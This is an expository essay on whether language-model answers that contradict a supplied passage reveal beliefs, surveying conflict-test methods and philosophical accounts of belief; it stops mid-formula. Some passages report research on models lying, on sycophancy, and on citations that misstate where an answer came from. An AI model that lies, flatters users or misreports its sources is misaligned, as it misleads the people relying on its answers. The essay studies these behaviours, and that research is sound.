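# Whether language model answers that contradict supplied context reveal underlying beliefs

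## When a passage contradicts what a model has learned

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns many facts in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Researchers can later give the model a false statement and ask about the same fact. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) uses this example: "The capital of France is London. What's the capital of France?" The model may answer London, following the passage, or Paris, following its training. It may give neither answer, by naming another city such as Lyon or refusing to reply. It may also report both, saying that the passage gives London but the capital is really Paris. What each reply shows about the model's beliefs is disputed.

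In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) ran simple tests on several models, using nearly 63,000 combinations of a country and a city. The models named either the city given in the prompt or the one they had learned at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the replies were something else.

Larger models seem more likely to report both the answer in a passage and the answer they learned. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) planted false values in documents. In 140 replies, about a quarter of the total, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the planted value and the value it had learned, and objected to the source. The 7-billion-parameter version did so once, and the smaller versions never did. Abbas and colleagues' planned scoring rule discarded all these replies as undecided, although they are arguably the most informative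 ones a model can give.

### How a model turns text into an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers repeatedly adjust the weights to make the actual next token in a huge collection of text more probable. A model trained on many sentences about Paris and France gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall in this way without the prompt supplying it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes it as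 knowledge that training embeds in the weights.

The context is all the text the model is given when it answers: the question, earlier turns of the conversation, any instructions, and any documents added by a user or a search tool. The context changes the probabilities the model computes for its answer but not its weights, so without the passage the model computes the old probabilities again. To see how a passage c affects a possible answer a to a question q, we compare P(a | q), the probability of the answer given the question alone, with P(a | q, c), its probability when the passage precedes the question.

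*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) reports such probabilities for 31 models, measured with prompts that name London as the capital of Poland and then ask for Poland's capital. The printed reply omits most of this information. If, after the passage about France, "London" has a probability of 0.51 and "Paris" 0.47, a program that always picks the most probable token prints "London", just as it would if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01.

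After pre-training, a base model only continues text, and it may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good replies, so that it answers instead. This teaches the model what sort of reply suits a request, which is different from learning facts about capitals. A tuned model may have learned to respect the document a user supplies, or to correct a user who is wrong, and these habits have opposite effects when a passage contradicts what the model has learned. Fouilhé and colleagues found that training after the base stage increased reliance on memory in some models and reduced it in others.

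A model's learned answer is the one it gives consistently when asked without a passage. The passage answer is the one the supplied text states or implies. A conflict test asks a question with a passage whose answer differs from the learned answer. The following rate is the share of conflict tests in which the model gives the passage answer.

A model's learned answer can be false. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained before the 2026 final, which has learned that Argentina are football's world champions and is contradicted by a passage that correctly reports Spain's victory. A model may also have no learned answer to contradict. Without any passage, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named the author of a book correctly 0% of the time. When such a model repeats the author given in a passage, it isn't overriding a learned answer.

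Published following rates are not all calculated the same way. The rate defined above is C / (C + M + O), where C is the number of replies that match the passage, M is the number that match the learned answer, and O is the number of all others. Du and colleagues use C / (C + M), which leaves out the other replies. With 60 passage answers, 20 learned answers and 20 others, the first formula gives 60% and the second gives 75%.

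### Three kinds of conflict

A survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, sorts conflicts by where the two conflicting claims come from. In a context-memory conflict, the supplied text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, as in the London example. Outside the laboratory, this happens mainly because facts have changed since training or because the text contains misinformation. In an inter-context conflict, two supplied texts contradict each other. In an intra-memory conflict, the model's own knowledge is inconsistent, and the model gives different answers when the same question is reworded.

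A conflict test should include only context-memory conflict, where a passage contradicts what the model has learned. If one passage names London, another names Paris and the model replies "Paris", the answer may have come from the second passage. Intra-memory conflict, where the model's learned answers contradict each other, is a more serious problem because a model whose answer changes with the wording of the question has no single learned answer for a passage to contradict. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this inconsistency mostly to contradictory training data, which is much harder for an experimenter to change than a passage.

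Augenstein describes experiments in which her group compared facts that never change with facts that change over time or depend on one's viewpoint. Altered passages swayed the models more on the facts that never change, even though one would expect the models to be more settled about those. A model's resistance to a passage is therefore a poor measure of how settled the fact is in its weights.

### The tempting inference and its rivals

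It is natural to interpret a conflict test like a conversation with a person, and to conclude that the model believes otherwise if it ignores the passage and has changed its mind if it follows it. Some research adopts this interpretation openly. Du and colleagues chose false statements as a clear way to measure a model's "belief update", and they treat a model that goes along with a false statement as having accepted it. Sometimes the interpretation enters unnoticed through word choice, as when *Task Matters* (2025) defines the conflict as one between a text and the model's "parametric beliefs".

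*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) uses terms from belief revision, the logical theory of how a rational agent should change its beliefs, but explicitly warns that the theory makes no claim about the inside of a language model. It separates compliance, where the passage dominates the answer, from resolution, where the model detects the conflict and chooses between the sources. Both processes can produce the same answer, such as "London".

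The effect of question wording is another reason for caution about inferring beliefs from these answers. Fouilhé and colleagues could shift the share of learned answers by up to 95 percentage points by rewording the question, while keeping the model and the false statement the same. If each reply revealed a belief, then a phrase such as "of course" could change what a model believes about geography.

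A model's answer has at least five possible explanations other than belief. The model may have misread the passage, copied from it, obeyed an instruction, distrusted the source or played a role.

A model that answers "Paris" when the passage says otherwise may not have properly processed the passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. Attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones, can lose the passage's content while the answer is forming, and other components can overwrite it with knowledge from training. Neither fault involves judging whether the passage is true. The paper also cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues on six models, in which adding a passage made the learned answer disappear in over 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant to the question. An irrelevant passage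 gives a model no reason to change its answer, so losing a learned answer does not by itself show that the passage persuaded the model.

In nearly every conflict test, the passage answer appears in the prompt and the learned answer does not. That alone gives the passage answer an advantage, because models tend to copy from the prompt. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. For example, putting the word "Promotion" before a question about Greece makes "Promotion" a likelier answer. The distracting words typically started at probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001 and became 10 to 100 times likelier. Even at the top of that range, they reach only about 0.1, so a stray word will seldom become the model's answer. False statements had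 a stronger effect than true ones, however, and Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences across 26 models. After reading "Paris is part of France", a model asked which country Tokyo is in becomes more likely to produce that sentence. The effect weakens as models grow, so copying explains more in the small models that dominate this research than it would in the largest ones.

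Many systems tell the model to answer only from the supplied facts. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports that six models scored 0.035 on F1 when they were given such an instruction and told that no facts were available. F1 measures agreement with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The models scored 0.299 on the same questions under a more permissive prompt, so the strict instruction had kept them from giving answers they could recall. When a model's answer follows a passage under such an instruction, it may likewise show only compliance.

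A model may still answer "Paris" because the passage looks unreliable, so that answer is weak evidence of how firmly its weights favour Paris. Du and colleagues worded the false claim in 19 ways. Appeals to an authority and a formal tone led to the passage's answer more often than average, while hedged claims and reports of someone else's opinion led to it less often. One of their sentences is "My brother believes the capital of France is London." A model can accept that sentence as true and still answer "Paris", because the sentence only reports what the brother believes.

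**Playing a role.** Text can also set up a pretence. Du and colleagues include suppositions, such as "Suppose London is the capital of France", and models also gave the passage's answer more often than average after these. Someone who answers "London" after that opening is going along with the supposition, and it would be odd to credit them with a new belief. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied fuller pretences in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by having models speak as historical figures. Llama 3.3 70B took on the character every time a prompt asked it to, yet prompting did little to change the internal signals that separate true statements from false ones. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that those signals may reflect something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Their result still shows that a model's assertions can change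 a lot while a measurable internal quantity barely changes.

### When passage and training agree

Even when a passage is correct, it can be hard to tell whether the model used it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) ask for the capital of Germany and supply a document that names Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The output would be the same whether the model used the document or answered from its weights and then looked for a text that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the statement. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

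Training a model to give separate answers from the passage and from memory helps only under some conditions. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) trained question-answering models to do this in *DisentQA*, labelling each answer by its source. When tested on passages with a false answer, a version trained on altered passages but not on empty or irrelevant ones gave the same answer under both labels 92% of the time. When training included all these types of passage, the figure fell to 18%. A model's own label for where an answer came from may therefore be wrong and needs checking.

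Abbas and colleagues used a conflict test to check whether a model's answers came from its documents or its memory. They took questions that the model had answered in agreement with the documents, replaced the relevant value throughout the documents with a false one, and asked again. If the answer changed to the false value, they counted the document as its source; if it stayed the same, they counted memory. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, these claims carried citations about as often as the rest, and an automatic checker that compares claims with documents did no better than chance at finding them.

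One weakness of the method is that the false value can itself cause the model to reject it. Abbas and colleagues traced 4.6% of Qwen2.5-7B's claims to memory when they moved a date by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Some of the extra cases may be claims the model had taken from the original document and kept only because the new date was absurd.

Users need to know whether an answer is based on the document they supplied. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) singles out law and medicine as fields where a plausible citation can lead users to place unwarranted trust in an answer the model recalled from training. A lawyer who asks what a contract provides needs that contract's terms, and an answer recalled from similar contracts may get most of them right but the disputed one wrong.

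### Why research on honesty needs an answer

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it. By that definition, the false reply "London" could be a lie if the model still believes that the capital is Paris and means to mislead. It could be an honest mistake if the passage has persuaded the model, and it is neither if the model is only relaying what the passage says.

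The same problem arises when the false claim comes from training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, consider a model trained to say the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or it may repeat the words by reflex without any belief about them. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had built to lie, and found limited evidence that those models held beliefs contrary to what they said.

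Ren and colleagues excluded from their benchmark any prompt that claimed "new evidence suggests" something, because it might change the model's belief or make it less certain, and they could then no longer tell a lie from a revised belief. A conflict test gives the model this same kind of contrary evidence.

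## What would count as a model's belief

Distinguishing a lie from a revised belief requires an account of what belief is. Philosophers disagree about this even for people, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about a model that reads "The capital of France is London" and answers either "London" or "Paris".

### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs if beliefs and desires explain its behaviour well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the view its best-known form in 1981, when he argued that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent is a believer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a recent version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough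 by assuming that it is rational and has them. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) explains that the evidence is the system's behaviour as a whole, and that no particular internal state has to correspond to a belief.

An interpretationist can infer little about a model's beliefs from a single answer, because beliefs explain behaviour only in combination with desires. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it, and one's other beliefs, were true. A model that answers "London" may believe that London is the capital of France and want to tell the truth. Or it may believe that Paris is the capital and want to report what the document says. Both combinations predict the same answer,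 but they predict different replies if the user, with the document still in the prompt, asks which city to fly to for a debate in the French parliament. An interpretationist would collect many such replies and credit the model with whatever beliefs and desires best predict them all.

Sometimes no combination of beliefs and desires predicts a model's replies well. A small change to a question can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs. Fouilhé and colleagues, for example, found that rewording had a large effect. If a model's replies about France's capital vary that much with the phrasing, an interpretationist should probably conclude that it has no settled belief about the capital while the passage is present.

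A closely related account, dispositionalism, identifies a belief with a disposition to behave as if something were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a narrow version that counts only behavioural and cognitive dispositions, and concludes that software agents built on language models can have beliefs. A dispositionalist has to say which conditions matter, because in a conflict test the same model is disposed to answer "Paris" when asked without a passage and "London" after reading one.

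In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers borrows the interpretationist definition but leaves open whether it captures real belief. A system has a "quasi-belief" if one can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. A person running a conflict test often only needs to know about quasi-beliefs. For example, whether the model will go on to book a flight to London doesn't depend on whether the state behind the booking counts as a real belief.

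### Belief as an internal state

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that believing something requires an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. On this view, two models could give identical answers but have different beliefs. Finding the claim represented inside the network is not enough to establish belief, because a model that repeats "London" from a passage would almost have to contain some internal trace of the sentence, whether or not it believed it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the general point that many representational states are not beliefs, and distinguishes beliefs by the standard of correctness that applies to them. For example, it is a mistake to believe that London is the capital of France, but not to suppose it for a moment.

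Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false, or assigns them a level of confidence, and that the model uses to produce its reply. They look inside the network partly because the usual methods for finding out what people believe work badly on models. Economists offer people bets or pay them for accurate forecasts, but a model cannot receive money, and money may not motivate it. Researchers can read and edit every number inside a model, though. Their usual tool is a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

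Accuracy requires the signal to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs, because we credit a model with beliefs to explain its success. An experimenter would check this on ordinary facts before introducing a false passage. The check can mislead because other properties often coincide with truth in the test data. Herrmann and Levinstein recall that earlier probes scored over 80% on common facts but fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

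In a conflict test, the prompt states something false, so being true and being stated in the prompt no longer coincide. If the signal marks the London sentence as true once the passage is added, it may have been tracking what the prompt states all along, or the model may have formed a false belief. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable rather than true, since whoever controls a model's training data and prompts could trick it into terrible beliefs, but they chose truth because it is easier to test. A false passage is a small trick of this kind, so accuracy can validate the signal before the passage is added but cannot explain why the signal then changed.

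Under the coherence condition, the signal should be roughly consistent, obey the laws of probability if it comes in degrees, and stay the same when a sentence is reworded. It should also work for combinations of sentences. Suppose that after the passage the signal gives "London is the capital of France" a probability of 0.9. France has one capital, so "Paris is the capital of France" should now have at most 0.1. If it stays at 0.9, the passage has added a claim without displacing the old one, and it would be hard to say what the model believes. Even a perfectly coherent signal might not be a belief, because many other things are coherent too. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples is being true in some particular possible world, so a model that keeps track of an imaginary France whose capital is London would meet the condition.

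Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects. A probe that detects what the model represents as true about Japan's capital and the relative size of numbers should also do so for London after the passage. If only a probe trained specially on false passages marks the London claim as true, the model is probably not representing it as it represents ordinary knowledge. However, the general probe may also fail because it is flawed. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal direction separating true from false differed between affirmative and negated sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity, though they expect better tools to find more uniformity.

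The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model advises taking an umbrella in the rain. Researchers then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends a newspaper, it was using that representation. In a conflict test, researchers would do the same to the model's representation of the London claim and see whether the answer returned to "Paris". If the model kept answering "London", something other than the supposed belief, perhaps copying, was producing the answer.

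That result would not show that the model lacks a belief about France. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest model and a deceptive one both use their beliefs, even though they say different things. A model reporting what a document says doesn't need to use its beliefs about the facts. A fair test of use requires a task in which the truth matters, such as the trip to parliament.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching internal features to beliefs are too fragile and should be grounded in behaviour. The condition of use partly addresses their objection, since it excludes any signal that makes no difference to what the model does.

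Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change within a conversation. For people, the standard Bayesian rule is P₁(A) = P₀(A | E), where the new probability of a claim A is its old probability given E, the strongest thing the person has learned. In a conflict test, the model learns that a passage names London as the capital. That is much weaker than learning that London is the capital, so the rule alone does not require a rational reader to switch to London.

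### Accepting a passage without believing it

People often reason from claims they think are false. *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (L. Jonathan Cohen, 1992) defines belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. A lawyer can choose to accept that a client is innocent, and build the defence on it, while privately believing the client is guilty, a belief the lawyer cannot simply choose to change.

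Michael Bratman's "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context", published the same year, emphasised that acceptance depends on the purpose at hand. Someone budgeting for building work may take it for granted that every cost will reach the top of its estimate, yet refuse to bet on it. In Bratman's account, whether a person believes a claim at a given moment does not depend on the task, and evidence shapes the belief more than convenience does.

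Most conflict tests put a passage before a question, often with an instruction to rely on the passage, much like a reading comprehension exam. If the passage says that London is the capital of France, a candidate asked for the capital "according to the text" will answer "London" even if they believe it is Paris. A model could do the same, so following the passage is poor evidence of belief unless the prompt makes clear that the user wants the truth.

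An answer of "Paris" is harder to explain as the model accepting the passage. But it may reflect only a policy of correcting users, and if the question asks only what the text says, "Paris" is wrong.

Bratman's account suggests that we can distinguish belief from acceptance by keeping the passage in the prompt and changing the purpose of the question. Removing the passage does not help, because the model then returns to its learned answer either way.

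Cohen's definitions are hard to apply to language models. If belief requires feeling, a model without feelings believes nothing, although it may still use claims as premises. Acceptance in Cohen's sense is also a choice, and it is no clearer whether models choose anything than whether they believe anything. His account still helps distinguish a premise confined to one task from a claim that affects everything the model does.

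The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, which they don't do when they merely read the same words aloud from a worksheet.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 models recognise this difference. The models judged whether sentences spoken by a fictional person, Robin, made sense. They answered "yes" more often when Robin read the factual half from a worksheet and then denied believing it than when Robin asserted the whole sentence. The gap averaged 53 percentage points for models that reasoned step by step before answering and 40 for those that did not. For an ordinary sentence, the worksheet raised the share of "yes" answers by only 6 and 15 points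 respectively.

The researchers then asked the models what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, what situation Robin might be in after saying the paradoxical sentence. The two sets of answers were often inconsistent. Many models accepted situations in which their earlier ratings implied Robin would never have said the sentence, and step-by-step reasoning made this more common. Their written reasoning suggests that they were applying a remembered rule about the paradox.

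The study therefore measures what models know about human assertion, not whether a model believes its own statements. It bears indirectly on conflict tests. Most of the models could distinguish between reading a sentence aloud and vouching for it when they judged someone else, so the same distinction might affect their own answers about a passage.

### Role-play and the holder of the belief

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, and co-authors have argued that a chatbot's talk is best understood as role-play. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) restates the idea, suggesting that it may be wrong to say that a simple chatbot literally has beliefs, but useful to say that it plays a character who has them. On this view, the underlying model is a simulator that can produce many characters. Several of them fit the text at any point in a conversation, and each reply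 narrows the range.

A passage about London is then a clue to which character should speak next, perhaps an assistant summarising a document or an inhabitant of an alternative Europe. The answer "London" shows what that character would say, and "Paris" may only mean that the character likes to correct errors. Sturgeon and colleagues found that historical roles changed a model's assertions far more than its internal truth signals, which is consistent with this account.

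Shanahan's reservations apply most strongly to systems that only exchange text. Nobody can usefully ask such a system whether the pot on the stove is full of water. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says the word "belief" gradually requires less caution as systems gain images, web access and the ability to run programs. The word best fits creatures whose behaviour changes with what they find out. A conflict test should therefore reveal more about a model that can look up the capital of France, because the experimenter can see whether it checks the claim and what it does with the result.

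If there is a belief, its holder could be the weights, the individual conversation or the character. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish stored representations, which are in the weights, from occurrent ones, which appear in the activations as the model processes a prompt. If the weights hold the belief, a passage cannot change it, and "London" can only hide or override it.

Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that beliefs must be able to change in response to strong evidence. By that standard, the fixed knowledge in a model's weights might not count as belief, while the short-lived states that respond to a passage could. This would count against the common assumption that a model's learned answer is its real belief and that an answer based on the passage departs from it.

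They offer two possible replies to the problem of instability, with opposite consequences for conflict tests. Perhaps each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, so that a model playing chess in one conversation and writing poetry in another is in effect two agents. The agent in the conversation containing the passage could then sincerely believe the answer is London, while the agent in another conversation believes it is Paris. Or perhaps a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and the model's words differ from its beliefs. "London" would then be insincere, although the printed answer would be the same as in the first case.

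Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even though different machines around the world run it at different times. Jonathan Birch denies that any such lasting mind exists, because several models may help produce one character during a conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against Birch in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*.

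Smolin and Wilder found some evidence that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they reason. They let models reason for a while, split the conversation into branches and measured the beliefs in each branch separately. Because of these changes, it is sometimes useful to distinguish a model's beliefs within one conversation from those of the base model.

### Degrees of belief

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, such as being 95% sure that Paris is the capital of France. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who report a model's confidence generally mean a literal mental state that helps cause behaviour. They find it plausible that models have such states but think the evidence is inconclusive. Probes can predict from a model's activations, better than chance, whether a statement is true. But they could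 also do this if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements.

Even if credences exist, Keeling and Street doubt that current techniques measure them. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is. Its reply comes from a random draw, however, so it may report a different figure the next time. Researchers can instead ask many times and count: if a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 runs, they infer a credence of about 95%. The count depends on settings that the user chooses. One of these is the temperature T, which divides the model's raw score x for each token before the scores become probabilities:

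pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

Lowering the temperature increases the advantage of the likeliest token. If, after the passage, "London" has a probability of 0.51 and "Paris" 0.47 at a temperature of 1, then at 0.1 "London" rises to about 0.69 and "Paris" falls to about 0.31. Someone measuring confidence by counting answers would report a large gain, although the model and the passage were the same. Keeling and Street accept that one can avoid this distortion by using the training temperature, typically 1, and allowing every token to be drawn, but they still see no positive reason to think that the counts track credences.

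Reading the probabilities directly raises another problem, because probabilities belong to tokens and credences to propositions. Keeling and Street consider several formulas for getting from one to the other. One of them asks the model a yes-or-no question about a claim X and calculates

cr(X) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where P(yes) is the total probability of "Yes" and its synonyms, and P(no) that of "No" and its synonyms. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the credence comes out as 0.75. The remaining 0.2 might belong to words such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim, and the formula ignores them. The result also changes when the question is put in different words with the same meaning.

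Conflict tests are open to the same criticism. Keeling and Street do not think anyone has established the link needed to infer a model's confidence from the difference between P(a | q) and P(a | q, c). Smolin and Wilder later tested whether a single underlying degree of belief can predict a model's answers to many prompts, and found that stated probabilities were fairly good measures of it, especially in highly capable models. That could satisfy an interpretationist. But Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean something that causes behaviour, and successful prediction alone does not show that such a thing exists.

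### Whether there is a belief to reveal

Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that a conflict test could uncover any belief. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. Shanahan argued that a bare language model does not really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words. On this view, a model answers "Paris" to one prompt and "London" to another because different words are likely to follow each prompt, so it has not changed its mind or contradicted itself.

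Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model may predict the next word of a physics textbook more easily if it represents some physics. Goldstein and Levinstein point to a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on its activations could classify each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. This is good evidence that training on sequences can produce representations of something beyond the sequences, though representing a board falls short of having a belief about France.

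Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make the more radical argument, in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model's "Paris" does not contradict the passage, because it makes no claim. The model might still have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein treat meaning and belief as separate questions, using the example of a person who pronounces French sentences without knowing French. The sounds may mean nothing, but the person still has beliefs. The two questions are harder to separate for an interpretationist, because on that view a system with no intentions or desires could not have beliefs either.

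### The accounts compared

| Account | What answering "Paris" against the passage would show | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | A belief in Paris, if that belief also helps predict the model's other replies | Replies to many different tasks with the passage still present |
| Representationalism | Little, until researchers identify the internal state behind the answer | A truth signal that is accurate, coherent, uniform and used |
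| Belief versus acceptance | That the model did not use the passage as a premise for this question | The same claim in a task with a different purpose |
| Role-play | What the current character would say | Replies in other roles, and behaviour when the model can check the claim |
| Belief held by a conversation | At most, what this conversation believes | Comparison with other conversations and branches |
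| Credences, as Keeling and Street see them | That "Paris" was a likely output, which may not reflect confidence | A reason to think that the measure tracks confidence |
| Scepticism about belief | Which words were likely to follow the prompt | For Shanahan, richer contact with the world; for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the right intentions |

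## Setting up a conflict: the learned answer and the contradicting passage

A conflict test needs a learned answer and a passage that contradicts it, whichever account of belief the experimenter favours. Both take more work than the Paris and London example suggests. Early studies disagreed about whether models tend to keep their learned answers or follow the passage, and much of the disagreement came from how researchers chose the questions and wrote the passages.

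### Establishing the learned answer

The simplest way to find a model's learned answer is to ask the question without a passage and record the reply. One reply is not enough, because a model that has never learned the capital of a small country will often name a city anyway, and that guess looks the same as a learned answer.

*Task Matters* describes a stricter filter. Its questions come from collections where each question has at least two defensible answers. For example, one text says that many people in the village of Kodimunai fish for a living, and another says that many work in fields such as medicine and engineering. The researchers show the model one answer at a time and ask whether it is correct, yes or no, using several wordings. They always take the model's most likely reply, so the result doesn't depend on chance. They keep a question only if the model accepts the same answer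 under every wording and rejects the alternative.

For the capital of France, the model would have to say yes to Paris and no to London every time. The London question is included because models tend to agree with whatever a user proposes, which is called sycophancy, and a model that agreed with everything would accept both cities and fail. The researchers warn that the filter reduces the effect of sycophancy without removing it. They call the set of facts that passes a "conservative lower bound" on the model's beliefs, presumably because a model may have learned a fact and still answer incorrectly when one question is worded oddly. Passing the filter shows only that the model answers consistently, which is all a conflict test requires.

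Of about 13,700 questions, the filter kept 7,250 for GPT-5.2, 2,893 for Mistral-7B and only 177 for OLMo2-7B. Following rates for these models therefore describe very different sets of questions, and anyone comparing models should also report results for the questions kept for all of them. The number of questions kept also depends on more than the model's knowledge, since the filter kept 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B but only 4,250 for the 14-billion-parameter version.

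Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, instead checked learned answers by asking each model for an answer and supporting background, then repeating the question with that background as a passage. If the answer changed, they discarded the question. On PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places and works, 2.3% of Llama2-70B's answers and 16.6% of Vicuna-33B's changed. The check is fairly weak because the same study found that models adopt almost any fluent passage, so a guess backed by an invented explanation would probably pass. The filter in *Task Matters* avoids this problem by showing no passage.

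### Guesses, gaps and changing facts

Xie and colleagues also discarded questions to which a model replied "Unknown". ChatGPT did this for 11% of the PopQA questions. Llama2-7B never did, although it answered 76% of them wrongly, so getting an answer from a model is weak evidence that it has learned one. Xie and colleagues kept wrong answers, reasoning that these are stored in the weights too. That is reasonable for errors a model makes consistently, such as naming the wrong producer of the film *The Cardinal*, but not for guesses. Asking several times, with different wordings and some randomness in token choice, should expose most guesses because the answers will vary. This works less well for true-or-false questions, where a model with a slight bias towards "true" can look consistent without having learned the answer.

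Questions that a model cannot answer are still useful as a comparison group. If a passage changes guesses and well-learned answers equally often, how often the model follows the passage reveals little about what it had learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports nearly equal rates for four of the five models when the prompt contained a single passage. These models followed the passage in 97% to 100% of cases when they were uncertain of the fact, and in 94% to 99% when they were certain.

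A passage about an event after the end of training may not contradict what the model learned. A model trained before the 2026 World Cup has no learned answer to "Who won the 2026 final?", so a passage about Spain's victory cannot contradict one. It does have a learned answer to "Who are the world champions?", which is Argentina, but that answer and the passage can both be true, at different times. A model that switches to Spain may simply be using newer information. The passage does contradict the learned answer if it and the question give the same date, for example if the question is "Who were the world champions in 2023?" and the passage says Spain held the title that year.

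Some facts have several competing answers in the training data. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which reports the experiments that Augenstein describes, sorts facts by how often people had edited them. Static facts had no recorded edits in the database Wikidata, and temporal facts had more than one. Disputable facts came from controversial Wikipedia articles in which one editor had reversed another's change. The paper calls a reply "persuaded" if it changed to the passage's answer and "stubborn" if the passage left it unchanged. Three models of about 7 billion parameters were persuaded on 61% to 78% of static facts and 45% to 61% of temporal ones. They were stubborn on 5% to 7% of static facts and 7% to 9% of temporal ones.

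Marjanović and colleagues suggest that learning several competing answers makes a model harder to persuade with a passage. But without a passage, the models answered only 9% to 13% of the static questions correctly, so many of the answers that the passages changed may have been guesses. Facts that nobody edits may also tend to concern obscure subjects. The researchers accounted for popularity in a statistical analysis of the temporal facts, and the number of edits was still the strongest predictor of persuasion. All their predictors together explained only 14% of the variation.

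They also tested whether a model's uncertainty predicts how it will respond to a passage. They drew ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

SE(x) ≈ −(1/V) Σᵥ log p(gᵥ | x)

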